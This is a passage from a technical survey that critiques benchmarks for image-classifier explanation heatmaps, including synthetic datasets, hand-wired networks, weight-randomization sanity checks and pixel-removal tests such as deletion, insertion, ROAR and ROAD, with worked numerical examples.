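Removing one part at a time identifies the first two networks but fails on the one that can use either part. Removing either part alone doesn't change that network's prediction, so both parts look unimportant, although removing them together has a large effect. If the single removals also barely change the network's scores, FunnyBirds' distractibility check would penalise a heatmap for highlighting either part. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference, which deletes one part at a time, assumes that parts act individually.

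Many FunnyBirds species can probably be identified from only some of their parts, since the 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible combinations. If the species were drawn at random, the tail and wings alone would identify about 40% of them, and the beak, tail and wings about 80%. Training on incomplete birds pushes a network to learn every part, but it may not need all of them to classify a complete bird.

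SMERF has the same difficulty under its conditional rules. When an image contains the large box and the letter A but no small box, the rule gives a negative label because of the large box, so the reference marks the box. But the letter A would also give a negative label without the box. Removing either object alone therefore leaves the answer unchanged, and we cannot tell from the outputs alone which one the network used. If the letter is B instead, removing the box changes the answer and removing the letter does not, so the reference is sound. 13 of the 15 methods did worst on this combination, and redundancy cannot explain those failures.

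Generated images let an evaluator test every combination of present and missing parts, which is rarely possible with photographs. Five bird parts have only 32 combinations, so covering all of them for the 500 test birds would take 16,000 images. The results would show which sets of parts can support the prediction. A heatmap with one number per pixel still couldn't show whether either of two parts is enough or both are needed, so the evaluator would have to decide in advance what a correct heatmap looks like in each case.

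### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Explanation methods that succeed on cartoon birds or white boxes may not succeed on photographs, where textures vary, objects lack clear borders and networks learn thousands of features. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and Hesse and colleagues recommend combining FunnyBirds with tests on photographs.

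In SMERF, Kim and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums and repeated the experiment. Worst-case scores were again lower for complex rules than for simple ones. They were also lower overall than on black backgrounds, and every method's worst case was far below the 50% threshold even under the simple rules. Kim and colleagues therefore regard scores on plain images as a rough upper bound for harder settings. The objects were still letters and boxes, so the experiment tests the effect of natural backgrounds but not of natural objects.

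Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts while designing FunnyBirds. The networks learned to ignore these additions and the results hardly changed, so the researchers kept the simpler images. They also argue that their findings translate well to real data because several agree with earlier work, such as a user study that found ProtoPNet's similarities unconvincing. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the methods would rank the same on photographs.

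The rankings do not carry over reliably from one generated dataset to another. Guided backpropagation ranked first on the textured backgrounds but did badly in SMERF, and Grad-CAM's rank in FunnyBirds depended on the network. None of these rankings is likely to hold for photographs in general.

A failure on simple images is often more informative than a success. If a method highlights an irrelevant letter in an image of only two objects on a black background, a user has little reason to trust it on a photo of a crowded street. But the simplicity of the images can also cause failures, as RISE's improvement on varied textures suggests. Before rejecting a method because it failed on generated images, an evaluator should check whether it still fails when the training images are more varied.

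## Tests on networks built or altered for the purpose

When several parts of an image carry the same information, the images alone cannot show which part a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023; not the Saliency-Bench team) trained a network on generated images whose label depended on objects in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their test showed that it used only the objects near the edge, so a mask of all the objects would have been the wrong reference for evaluating explanations.

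SMERF checked its networks' outputs on every combination of objects, but those networks still learned their own way of computing the rule. Experimenters can control the network as well as the images by setting its weights by hand or cutting connections, so that they know in advance what it can use. However, this makes the network less like the ones people want to explain.

### A network with hand-set weights

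The main network in *AttributionLab* names the dominant colour in an image. Each image has a plain background and patches of several other colours, and the correct class is the colour that covers the most pixels. The network first has to recognise exact colour values, which ReLU units can do:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

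For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value $(r, g, b)$, and the detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ is

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

which is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the detections, so each class score is the number of pixels of that colour. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, roughly half as many as a small ResNet.

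The output therefore depends on every patch pixel and on no background pixels. Because of the softmax, orange pixels raise the probability of "orange" and blue pixels lower it. With three orange pixels and two blue ones, that probability is 73%. Removing an orange pixel lowers it to 50%, and removing a blue one instead raises it to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues divide each heatmap by its largest absolute value, then compute precision, the share of heat on the relevant pixels, and recall, the average heat on those pixels. A method passes if the $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 0.5. Including recall makes this test stricter than the energy-based pointing game. If all the heat lies on relevant pixels but most of them have only a fifth of the maximum, precision is 1, recall is about 0.2, and the method fails with an $F_1$ of 0.33. The added strictness is reasonable here because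 all the relevant pixels matter equally.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks | passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive and negative pixels separately |
| LIME | passes or fails depending on the software that divides the image into segments |
| Integrated Gradients | passes with the background colour as baseline, fails with black |
| Occlusion | passes with the background colour as fill, fails with an incorrect one |
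| Grad-CAM, and two methods that learn a mask (IBA and ExPerturb) | pass on positive pixels, against a smoothed reference |

The passes in the last row are less impressive than the others. Zhang and colleagues scored those methods only on positive pixels, because the methods cannot produce negative scores, and smoothed the reference to allow for coarse heatmaps.

Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so its precision is perfect by construction when the baseline is the background colour. Photographs have no single colour that marks empty background, so this pass is weak evidence that the method works on them. The failure with a black baseline is more informative because a small mismatch was enough to cause it. The background was already nearly black, with a value of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

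Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check tests that remove or insert pixels. They added channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and disturb the counting at random, to imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on unusual images. This disturbance lowered the correlation between an insertion test's ranking of explanation methods and the ranking based on the known reference from 0.42 to 0.02.

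### Wiring a class score to one cell of a grid

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) keeps a network's trained weights and changes only its connections. Its test starts from the grid pointing game, which arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The score for a class is the share of positive heat inside its cell, as in the energy-based pointing game, so a uniform heatmap scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Even so, in an ordinary network every cell can affect every class score. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the other breed, so a heatmap that highlights both dogs may be correct.

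Rao and colleagues' disconnected version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification layers. The score for the class in the top left cell depends on that cell alone, so any highlighting elsewhere is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell. A method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not it can affect the score, will highlight both.

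Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, which is harder. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, treating any earlier layers as preprocessing. The table gives results for VGG11 and ResNet18. The LRP results come from a 2023 extension to deeper networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152.

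| Method | Ordinary grid, input | Ordinary grid, final layer | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | little better than chance | about as good as Grad-CAM | nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | very poor | good | worse than on the ordinary grid, even at the final layer |
| Occlusion | weaker | better | good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |
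| LRP, with one choice of rules | strong | strong | nearly perfect at every layer |

Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over Integrated Gradients on the ordinary grid therefore came from explaining fewer layers. Blurring the heatmap had a similar effect. On VGG11, a blurred Integrated Gradients heatmap at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring sums positive and negative scores within a neighbourhood, so noise that alternates in sign cancels out.

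The disconnected grid reverses the order because of how Grad-CAM computes its weights. Suppose an activation map has a total activation of 12 in each of the two cells that show the repeated class, and zero elsewhere. The gradient of the class score is 1 throughout the connected cell, at the top left, and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map, which gives ¼, and multiplies the whole map by it. Both cells get a heat of 3, so the localization score is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each location by its own gradient, gives 12 to the connected cell and 0 to the other. Rao and colleagues found that Layer-CAM does not have this problem.

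Gradient methods, by contrast, were almost certain to pass, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero, and so is anything multiplied by it. Their nearly perfect scores show that they do not highlight regions disconnected from the output, but not that they rank the connected regions correctly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot evaluate a heatmap within the correct cell.

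The scoring may partly explain RISE's poor result. Rao and colleagues attribute it to RISE's random masks, which give equal credit to every visible pixel. But RISE's formula also gives a pixel with no influence the average class score over all masks instead of zero. If that average is 0.3 and the relevant pixels get 0.4, the correct cell receives 0.4/(0.4 + 3 × 0.3), or 31% of the heat. Subtracting the average first would be fairer to RISE.

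In the extension, Rao and colleagues report that LRP scored well only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. They also point out that one could build a network with the same outputs in which LRP sends relevance through the disconnected cells. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to LRP.

### Does a failure carry over to ordinary networks?

Zhang and colleagues argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method works on any CNN, but that passing on one network does not establish it. The logic is sound, but a user wants to know whether the method works on a particular trained network, and the hand-set network is unusual. If it is set to detect the colour (255, 127, 0), it does not respond to a pixel of (254, 127, 0), although no person could see the difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained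 one.

A failure on a network built or altered for a test is more likely to occur in ordinary networks if its cause is also present in them. Grad-CAM makes errors on the disconnected grid because it averages a gradient that differs between locations. In a standard ResNet, the final activation maps go through average pooling and a single linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every location and averaging loses nothing. The error on the disconnected ResNet is therefore not evidence against using Grad-CAM on the final layer of an ordinary one. In a standard VGG network, the fully connected layers give locations different weights, so the same error can occur.

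In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they tested still gave positive scores to that part. This network is closer to ordinary use than either the hand-set network or the grid, because its weights were learned with the constraint in place. However, the experimenters know less about it, since they can be sure that heat in the unseen part is wrong but do not know which features the network uses in the rest of the image.

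Work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have extended the hand-set image networks. A related experiment, *FlyHack* (2026), uses a visual network wired like a fly's brain and compares each connection's attribution score with the measured effect of replacing that connection. The methods ranked the important connections highly under every baseline, but the sizes of their scores were meaningful only for the replacement they were designed for. The scores are for connections, not pixels, so the result supports the *AttributionLab* finding about baselines only indirectly.

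### Scrambling the weights

The most widely used test of this kind, which needs no reference, comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It compares a method's heatmaps of the same photograph before and after the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. A method passes if the heatmap changes. The cascading version randomizes the layers one after another, from the output back to the input. Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others intact.

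Randomizing the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, changed the gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The guided backpropagation heatmaps did not change even when every weight was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation heatmaps together.

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomization stayed high when absolute values were used, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies by the input, which keeps bright pixels prominent whatever the weights are, but the weights determine the signs.

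Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were now unrelated to its shape.

A method that fails these tests produces the same outline for the trained and the random network, so the outline cannot show the user what the network learned. However, even a random network can be more sensitive to the object in an image than to the background. *ConwayNet* (2026) measured gradients on and off the object. In ordinary untrained networks, the gradient per pixel was typically about 12 times as large on the object as off it, and training reduced this to about 3 times. Some similarity between the two networks' heatmaps may therefore be correct.

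Passing proves much less, because the test only measures whether the heatmap changes. If a network relies on the leaves, a method that highlights the beak before scrambling and a branch afterwards will pass, even though its first heatmap is wrong.

### How much should a heatmap change?

A method can pass by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For two patches $A$ and $B$, one factor of SSIM is

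$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two independent patches of noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the expected value of this factor is close to zero. Random dots that ignore the network would look as if they depended strongly on its weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help to explain why they score so well.

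Binder and colleagues also found that the test's ranking conflicts with another measure. They blurred the regions that each method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed the output far more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Blurring has its own problems, but it measures a property of the trained network.

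Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no layer above them can use it, so the heatmap should still not highlight the lake. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is at least five times as strong as a second group of the same size, and its randomly weighted sum is positive, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 6% by their formula. In a ResNet, skip connections carry information around the randomized layer, and the class scores can remain strongly correlated with the original ones. These arguments are much weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer is left, and guided backpropagation failed there too.

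Other researchers traced the results to the choice of task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to classify each object. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network, so both passed. Guided backpropagation had failed on photographs, but this result shows that its heatmaps can sometimes depend on training. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the experimenters draw the random weights.

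Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of how similar it is to the original. A method that always returns noise should no longer pass, because its heatmaps are equally complex before and after randomization. But a rise in complexity does not show that the original heatmap identified the features the model relied on.

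Binder and colleagues recommend using the original test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.28 between its masks for trained and fully random networks on 100 ImageNet photographs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that heatmaps from its SplitLRP method hardly changed when the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized (rank correlation about 1.00), but treats the test as only a complementary diagnostic.

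There is no agreed threshold for passing a randomization test. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports that a steering network's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after complete randomization, and concludes that the heatmaps depend substantially on the trained weights. Comparing heatmaps from two separately trained networks that steer equally well would help to interpret this number. If their correlation were 0.9, a fall to 0.56 would suggest that training matters. If it were only 0.6, the randomized network's heatmaps would be almost as similar to the originals as those of another trained network, and 0.56 would be poor evidence that the heatmaps reflect what the network learned.

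## Tests that remove image features and measure the output

Unlike a randomization test, which changes the network and checks whether the heatmap changes, a removal test changes the image and measures the network's output. If a heatmap ranks the parts of a photograph correctly, removing the top-ranked part should lower the output more than removing any other part. The evaluator needs no annotation masks, planted features or special networks, so removal is the easiest way to measure what a network relies on in ordinary photographs. But a CNN requires a number at every pixel, so the evaluator can only remove a part by replacing its pixels with other values.

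### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two removal tests. Deletion has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill, run the network and record the output for the class.
3. Replace the next few per cent and repeat until the fill covers the whole image.
4. Plot the outputs against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

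A small area under the deletion curve is good because the output should drop sharply early on. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define both areas as sums over the steps. Let $u_{1:i}$ be the top $i$ of $d$ pixels, $\neg u_{1:i}$ the remaining pixels, and $\Pi(x, v)$ the image $x$ with a fill in place of the pixels in $v$. Dividing by $d$ turns the sums into average outputs:

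$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})\big)$$

Like average precision, both scores depend only on the order of the pixels.

The two tests can disagree about the same heatmap. Suppose a network recognises a species from its beak or its wings, whichever is visible, and a heatmap ranks the beak first, the leaves second and the wings third. The heatmap does well on insertion because the output rises as soon as the beak appears, but badly on deletion because the output stays high until the wings are removed. If the network needs both the beak and the wings, the heatmap does badly on insertion and well on deletion.

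### How the fill can reverse a ranking

Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for a photograph. An evaluator removes two regions, separately and together, filling them with either black or blur.

| Removed | Output with black fill | Output with blur |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| region 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| region 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Heatmap A ranks region 1 first and heatmap B ranks region 2 first. If removed regions are filled with black, A has a deletion score (lower is better) of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20 and B has 0.35, so A does better. If removed regions are blurred instead, A has 0.45 and B has 0.25, so B does better.

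This could easily happen with a real bird. Region 1 might be a plain yellow breast, which keeps its colour when blurred. Region 2 might be a finely barred wing, which looks like another species' plain wing when blurred but does not look like a wing when blacked out.

Even in a simple linear model, the best order for removing pixels can depend on the fill. Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the output is 8. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output to 2, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 6. With a zero fill, the best order ranks pixels by their value times their weight. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input produce this order on any linear model.

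They then consider a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. On average, this raises the output by half the pixel's weight, so the pixel's original value no longer matters. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for this fill, but their proof seems to have the direction backwards. In the example, adding noise to the first pixel raises the output to 9.5 on average, while adding it to the second raises it to 9. Lower outputs give better Deletion scores, so it is better to start with the pixel that has the smaller weight. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on different quantities under the two fills.

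### The search for a neutral fill

Picard and colleagues also tested the effect on real networks, in a paper dated June 2024 that appeared in December 2025. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their fills included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with only some of its frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

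The insertion ranking was much more stable on the ResNet-50, but this may not be because insertion measures faithfulness well. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from closer ones. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal again, which would explain the stable ranking even if the heatmaps weren't faithful.

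Picard and colleagues found that rankings based on the insertion score minus the deletion score also changed when they used fills that remove more information. Other researchers had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure.

A good fill should remove the information in a region without making the image unfamiliar. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Most were also not neutral, since the network still confidently predicted some class when the fill covered the whole image.

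Generative models can fill the removed region with realistic content, but they can also put back the feature that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap ranks the snow first, so the evaluator removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output stays high, and the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. A heatmap that ranks the dog first scores no better, because the generative model replaces the dog with snow too.

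Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for each network. They optimise an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that almost nothing reaches the final layer. This fill removed more information than the standard fills for a given amount of unfamiliarity. They judged it by that trade-off and did not test it on networks whose important features are known, so it may not produce more accurate rankings.

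### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on altered images. Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with several fractions of the pixels removed. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar replacement pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

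However, retraining changes what the test measures. The earlier species has a hooked beak and blue wings, and a network might identify it using only the beak. A faithful heatmap would then mark the beak. After the evaluator removes the beaks and retrains, the new network learns to use the wings and is as accurate as before, so ROAR gives the faithful heatmap a poor score. ROAR tests whether the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels lack. This is a property of the dataset, so ROAR cannot directly show what the original network relied on.

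The removed region's shape can also indicate the class. If a heatmap covers a bird precisely, blacking out those pixels leaves a black silhouette, and the new network may learn to recognise species by their outlines. Accuracy then stays high even though the heatmap marked the right pixels. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because testing ten methods at five removal levels takes at least 50 training runs.

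ROAD (Remove And Debias) avoids retraining and tries to hide the shape of the removed region. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) describes it as a deletion test that fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear interpolation. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so ROAD calculates each missing pixel from its neighbours. If adjacent pixels are missing, it solves for their values together.

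For example, take a row of four pixels with values 10, $a$, $b$ and 40. If each missing value must equal the average of its two neighbours, then

$$a = \frac{10 + b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a + 40}{2}$$

and the solution is $a = 20$ and $b = 30$. Adding a little noise makes the patch less conspicuously smooth. A real image produces a much larger system of equations, so ROAD is slower than painting a region black, although it is far cheaper than retraining.

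ROAD still depends on filling in the pixels it removes. For example, interpolating across a removed region of willow leaves produces a smooth green patch. This may barely change the output of a network that relies on green color, but it may greatly change the output of one that relies on the leaves' edges.

### Masking without a fill

Vision transformers mix information between image patches through a mechanism called attention. An evaluator can remove selected patches from the calculation without a fill by blocking attention to them. In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues compared this method with three fills, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant.

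Two of the fills were black and white values well outside the range of the test scans, and the third was each scan's own minimum intensity. The table shows the average area under the deletion curve on 116 test samples, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention with gradients. HiResCAM, like Layer-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
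|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The random ranking serves as a dummy heatmap, and comparing the methods with it shows that the test with black fill is almost useless here. Every method scored within about 0.01 of random, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. All the scores are close to one third, roughly what one would expect from a three-class network whose output no longer depends on the scan. Removing a few patches probably disrupted the network so much that the order of removal no longer mattered. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over random grew to 0.176.

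Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but the data for the methods in the table support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led in all four columns, with differences well within the uncertainty, and Grad-SAM always ranked above HiResCAM. The replacement mainly affected whether the test could distinguish the methods from chance. The table omits another method, GMAR, because the paper gives conflicting values for one of its variants under attention masking (0.412 and 0.445).

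Attention masking can't be used with ordinary CNNs, because their filters need an input at every location. The network in this study classified only 57% of test samples correctly. The ranking of methods may differ on a more accurate network, although a faithful heatmap should describe a weak network as well as a strong one.

### Hide and Seek on CelebA

Removal can also measure how much a network relies on a concept across many images. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this. Given a concept such as "smiling", a model that relates images to text selects the 50 images that best match it and finds the matching patches in each one. The method hides those patches, usually about 7% of the image, and measures how much the network's output changes. For each image, it uses whichever of seven fills best removes the concept, as measured by the same image-text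 model. It then averages the changes and divides by their standard deviation, which lowers the scores of concepts with inconsistent effects.

To create a reference for evaluating these scores, Tokas and colleagues trained networks to predict two CelebA attributes, "attractive" and "male". They used part masks from CelebAMask-HQ to black out the regions belonging to 26 other attributes. For each of the 52 concept-class pairs, they treated the average change in predicted probability over 100 images as the concept's true importance. They then calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference.

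The table compares Hide and Seek with TCAV and with three versions of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM). A PCBM is a substitute model that scores an image for each concept, then predicts the original network's output from a weighted sum of those scores. Each concept's weight serves as the measure of its importance. The three PCBM versions use different models to recognise concepts.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
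|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | 0.180 | 0.258 | 0.164 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.149 | 0.201 | 0.142 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.291 | 0.197 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.507 |

With 52 pairs, a method with no information would produce correlations between roughly −0.27 and 0.27 about 95% of the time. Most of the TCAV and PCBM results are within that range, while all three for Hide and Seek are well above it. Hide and Seek also had the highest correlations on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, though they were lower than its correlations here, at 0.26 to 0.34.

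The comparison favours Hide and Seek because it and the reference both hide a region and record the change in output. If any dark patch near the mouth strongly changes the network's output, both may wrongly indicate that the network relies on smiling. TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept without hiding anything, so its results could be accurate and still differ from the reference.

The masks also outline parts rather than attributes. Blacking out blond hair removes its shape, length and colour together, so the reference cannot show whether the network relied on the colour.

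Tokas and colleagues also chose some of their settings by comparing results with this same reference. They used SigLIP as the image-text model because it agreed best with the reference on CelebA. With CLIP and the same preprocessing, the correlation on ResNet-18 was 0.237, lower than TCAV's 0.319. Much of the lead therefore depends on a choice that someone without a reference could not check.

### The shortcut experiment

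Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the shared use of masking could inflate their correlations, so they ran a second experiment. They added a coloured block at a fixed position to some training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained separate networks with the block in 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10%. As this share rises, a network can rely more on the block and less on the real image content.

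They measured each network's shift toward depending on the block by comparing its accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on images that had blocks at the same rate as in training. This comparison, rather than masking, provides the reference for judging an explanation method, which should assign less importance to real concepts as the network comes to depend on the block.

The average size of Hide and Seek's scores followed the expected pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, respectively. Two of the PCBM versions also did well on CelebA, with 0.71 and 0.66, but had negative correlations on COCO-Stuff. The third had negative correlations on both datasets. The paper's text mentions 4 shortcut rates, but its table lists 11, which fits the published p-values.

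This is a reasonable reply to part of the objection because it shows that Hide and Seek can detect when a network stops using the ordinary content of an image. But the experiment averages over all concepts, so it doesn't test whether the method correctly ranks smiling above eyeglasses, which was the purpose of the 52 pairs.

Hiding random patches might produce the same decline, because a network that uses only the block will hardly react to changes elsewhere. Tokas and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment with randomly placed patches of the same size. If the decline in those scores tracked reliance just as closely, the original experiment would not show that Hide and Seek had found the right concepts.

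### Do the scores agree with one another?

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared several scores on ImageNet photographs, using eight explanation methods. Unlike Picard and colleagues, they found that different versions of the same test largely agreed. Insertion scores with a constant fill and with blur had an average rank correlation of 0.82 when the test changed one pixel at a time. The correlation between deletion scores with a constant fill and with random noise was 0.97.

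The two findings may be compatible. Vandersmissen and Oramas appear to have calculated these correlations across images for one explanation method at a time and then averaged them. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images with black fill, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with blur. Method B has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with both. Each method ranks the images in the same order under both fills, so its correlation is 1. But A scores better than B on every image with black fill and worse on every image with blur.

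The same issue affects their comparison of insertion with deletion. After aligning the scores so that higher was better for both, they found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 and concluded that the two tests rest on opposite notions of a good explanation. Differences between photographs could account for part of the negative correlation. If the network gives one photograph an output of 0.99 and another 0.40, the first will usually have a larger area under both curves. That counts as a good insertion score and a bad deletion score, regardless of the heatmap. Dividing each curve by the output for the intact photograph would remove much of this effect.

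Some of the conflict between insertion and deletion scores is real, because it also appears between methods. Coarse heatmaps, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE, did better on insertion, while finely scattered ones from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did better on deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that blurring the scattered heatmaps considerably improved their insertion scores and slightly worsened their deletion scores.

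Blurring also changed SmoothGrad's ROAD score from 0.447, by far the worst of the eight methods, to 0.185, the third best. Lower is better on ROAD, so the published table contradicts the paper's comment that gradient methods do well on it. ROAD and deletion scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.93 across images but gave conflicting results for SmoothGrad, which is further evidence that such correlations don't show whether methods keep their order.

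The pointing game had almost no correlation with the removal scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas therefore advise against using object localization to judge explanations.

### LRP on birds

In the bird comparison in *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025), LRP had a mean IoU of 0.000 but the best (lowest) deletion score among the baselines shown. An evaluator would therefore reject or choose LRP depending on which metric they trusted.

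Both results could come from the scattered dots in LRP's heatmaps, which keep its IoU low wherever they fall. Removing the dots also leaves specks in the image, which may change the network's output even if the network didn't rely on the removed pixels. Vandersmissen and Oramas note that changing the pixels with the highest gradients can greatly reduce the output, which is how attackers fool networks with changes that people barely notice.

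To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator could shift the same pattern of dots to another part of the bird and remove those pixels instead. If the output falls just as quickly, the low deletion score comes from the dot pattern and not from LRP having found the pixels the model relies on.

### Does one photograph predict the next?

A score is more useful for choosing a method if the method that wins on one photograph usually wins on others. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, measured this on CUB and four other datasets with a ResNet-50. They treated each photograph as a judge that ranks 12 explanation methods, and calculated the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

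$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so $\alpha$ is 1 if all the photographs produce the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

Agreement varied greatly between scores. On a dataset of cars, $\alpha$ was 0.61 for average drop, which multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures the loss of confidence. $\alpha$ was only 0.07 for the reverse version, which keeps the parts the heatmap marks as unimportant.

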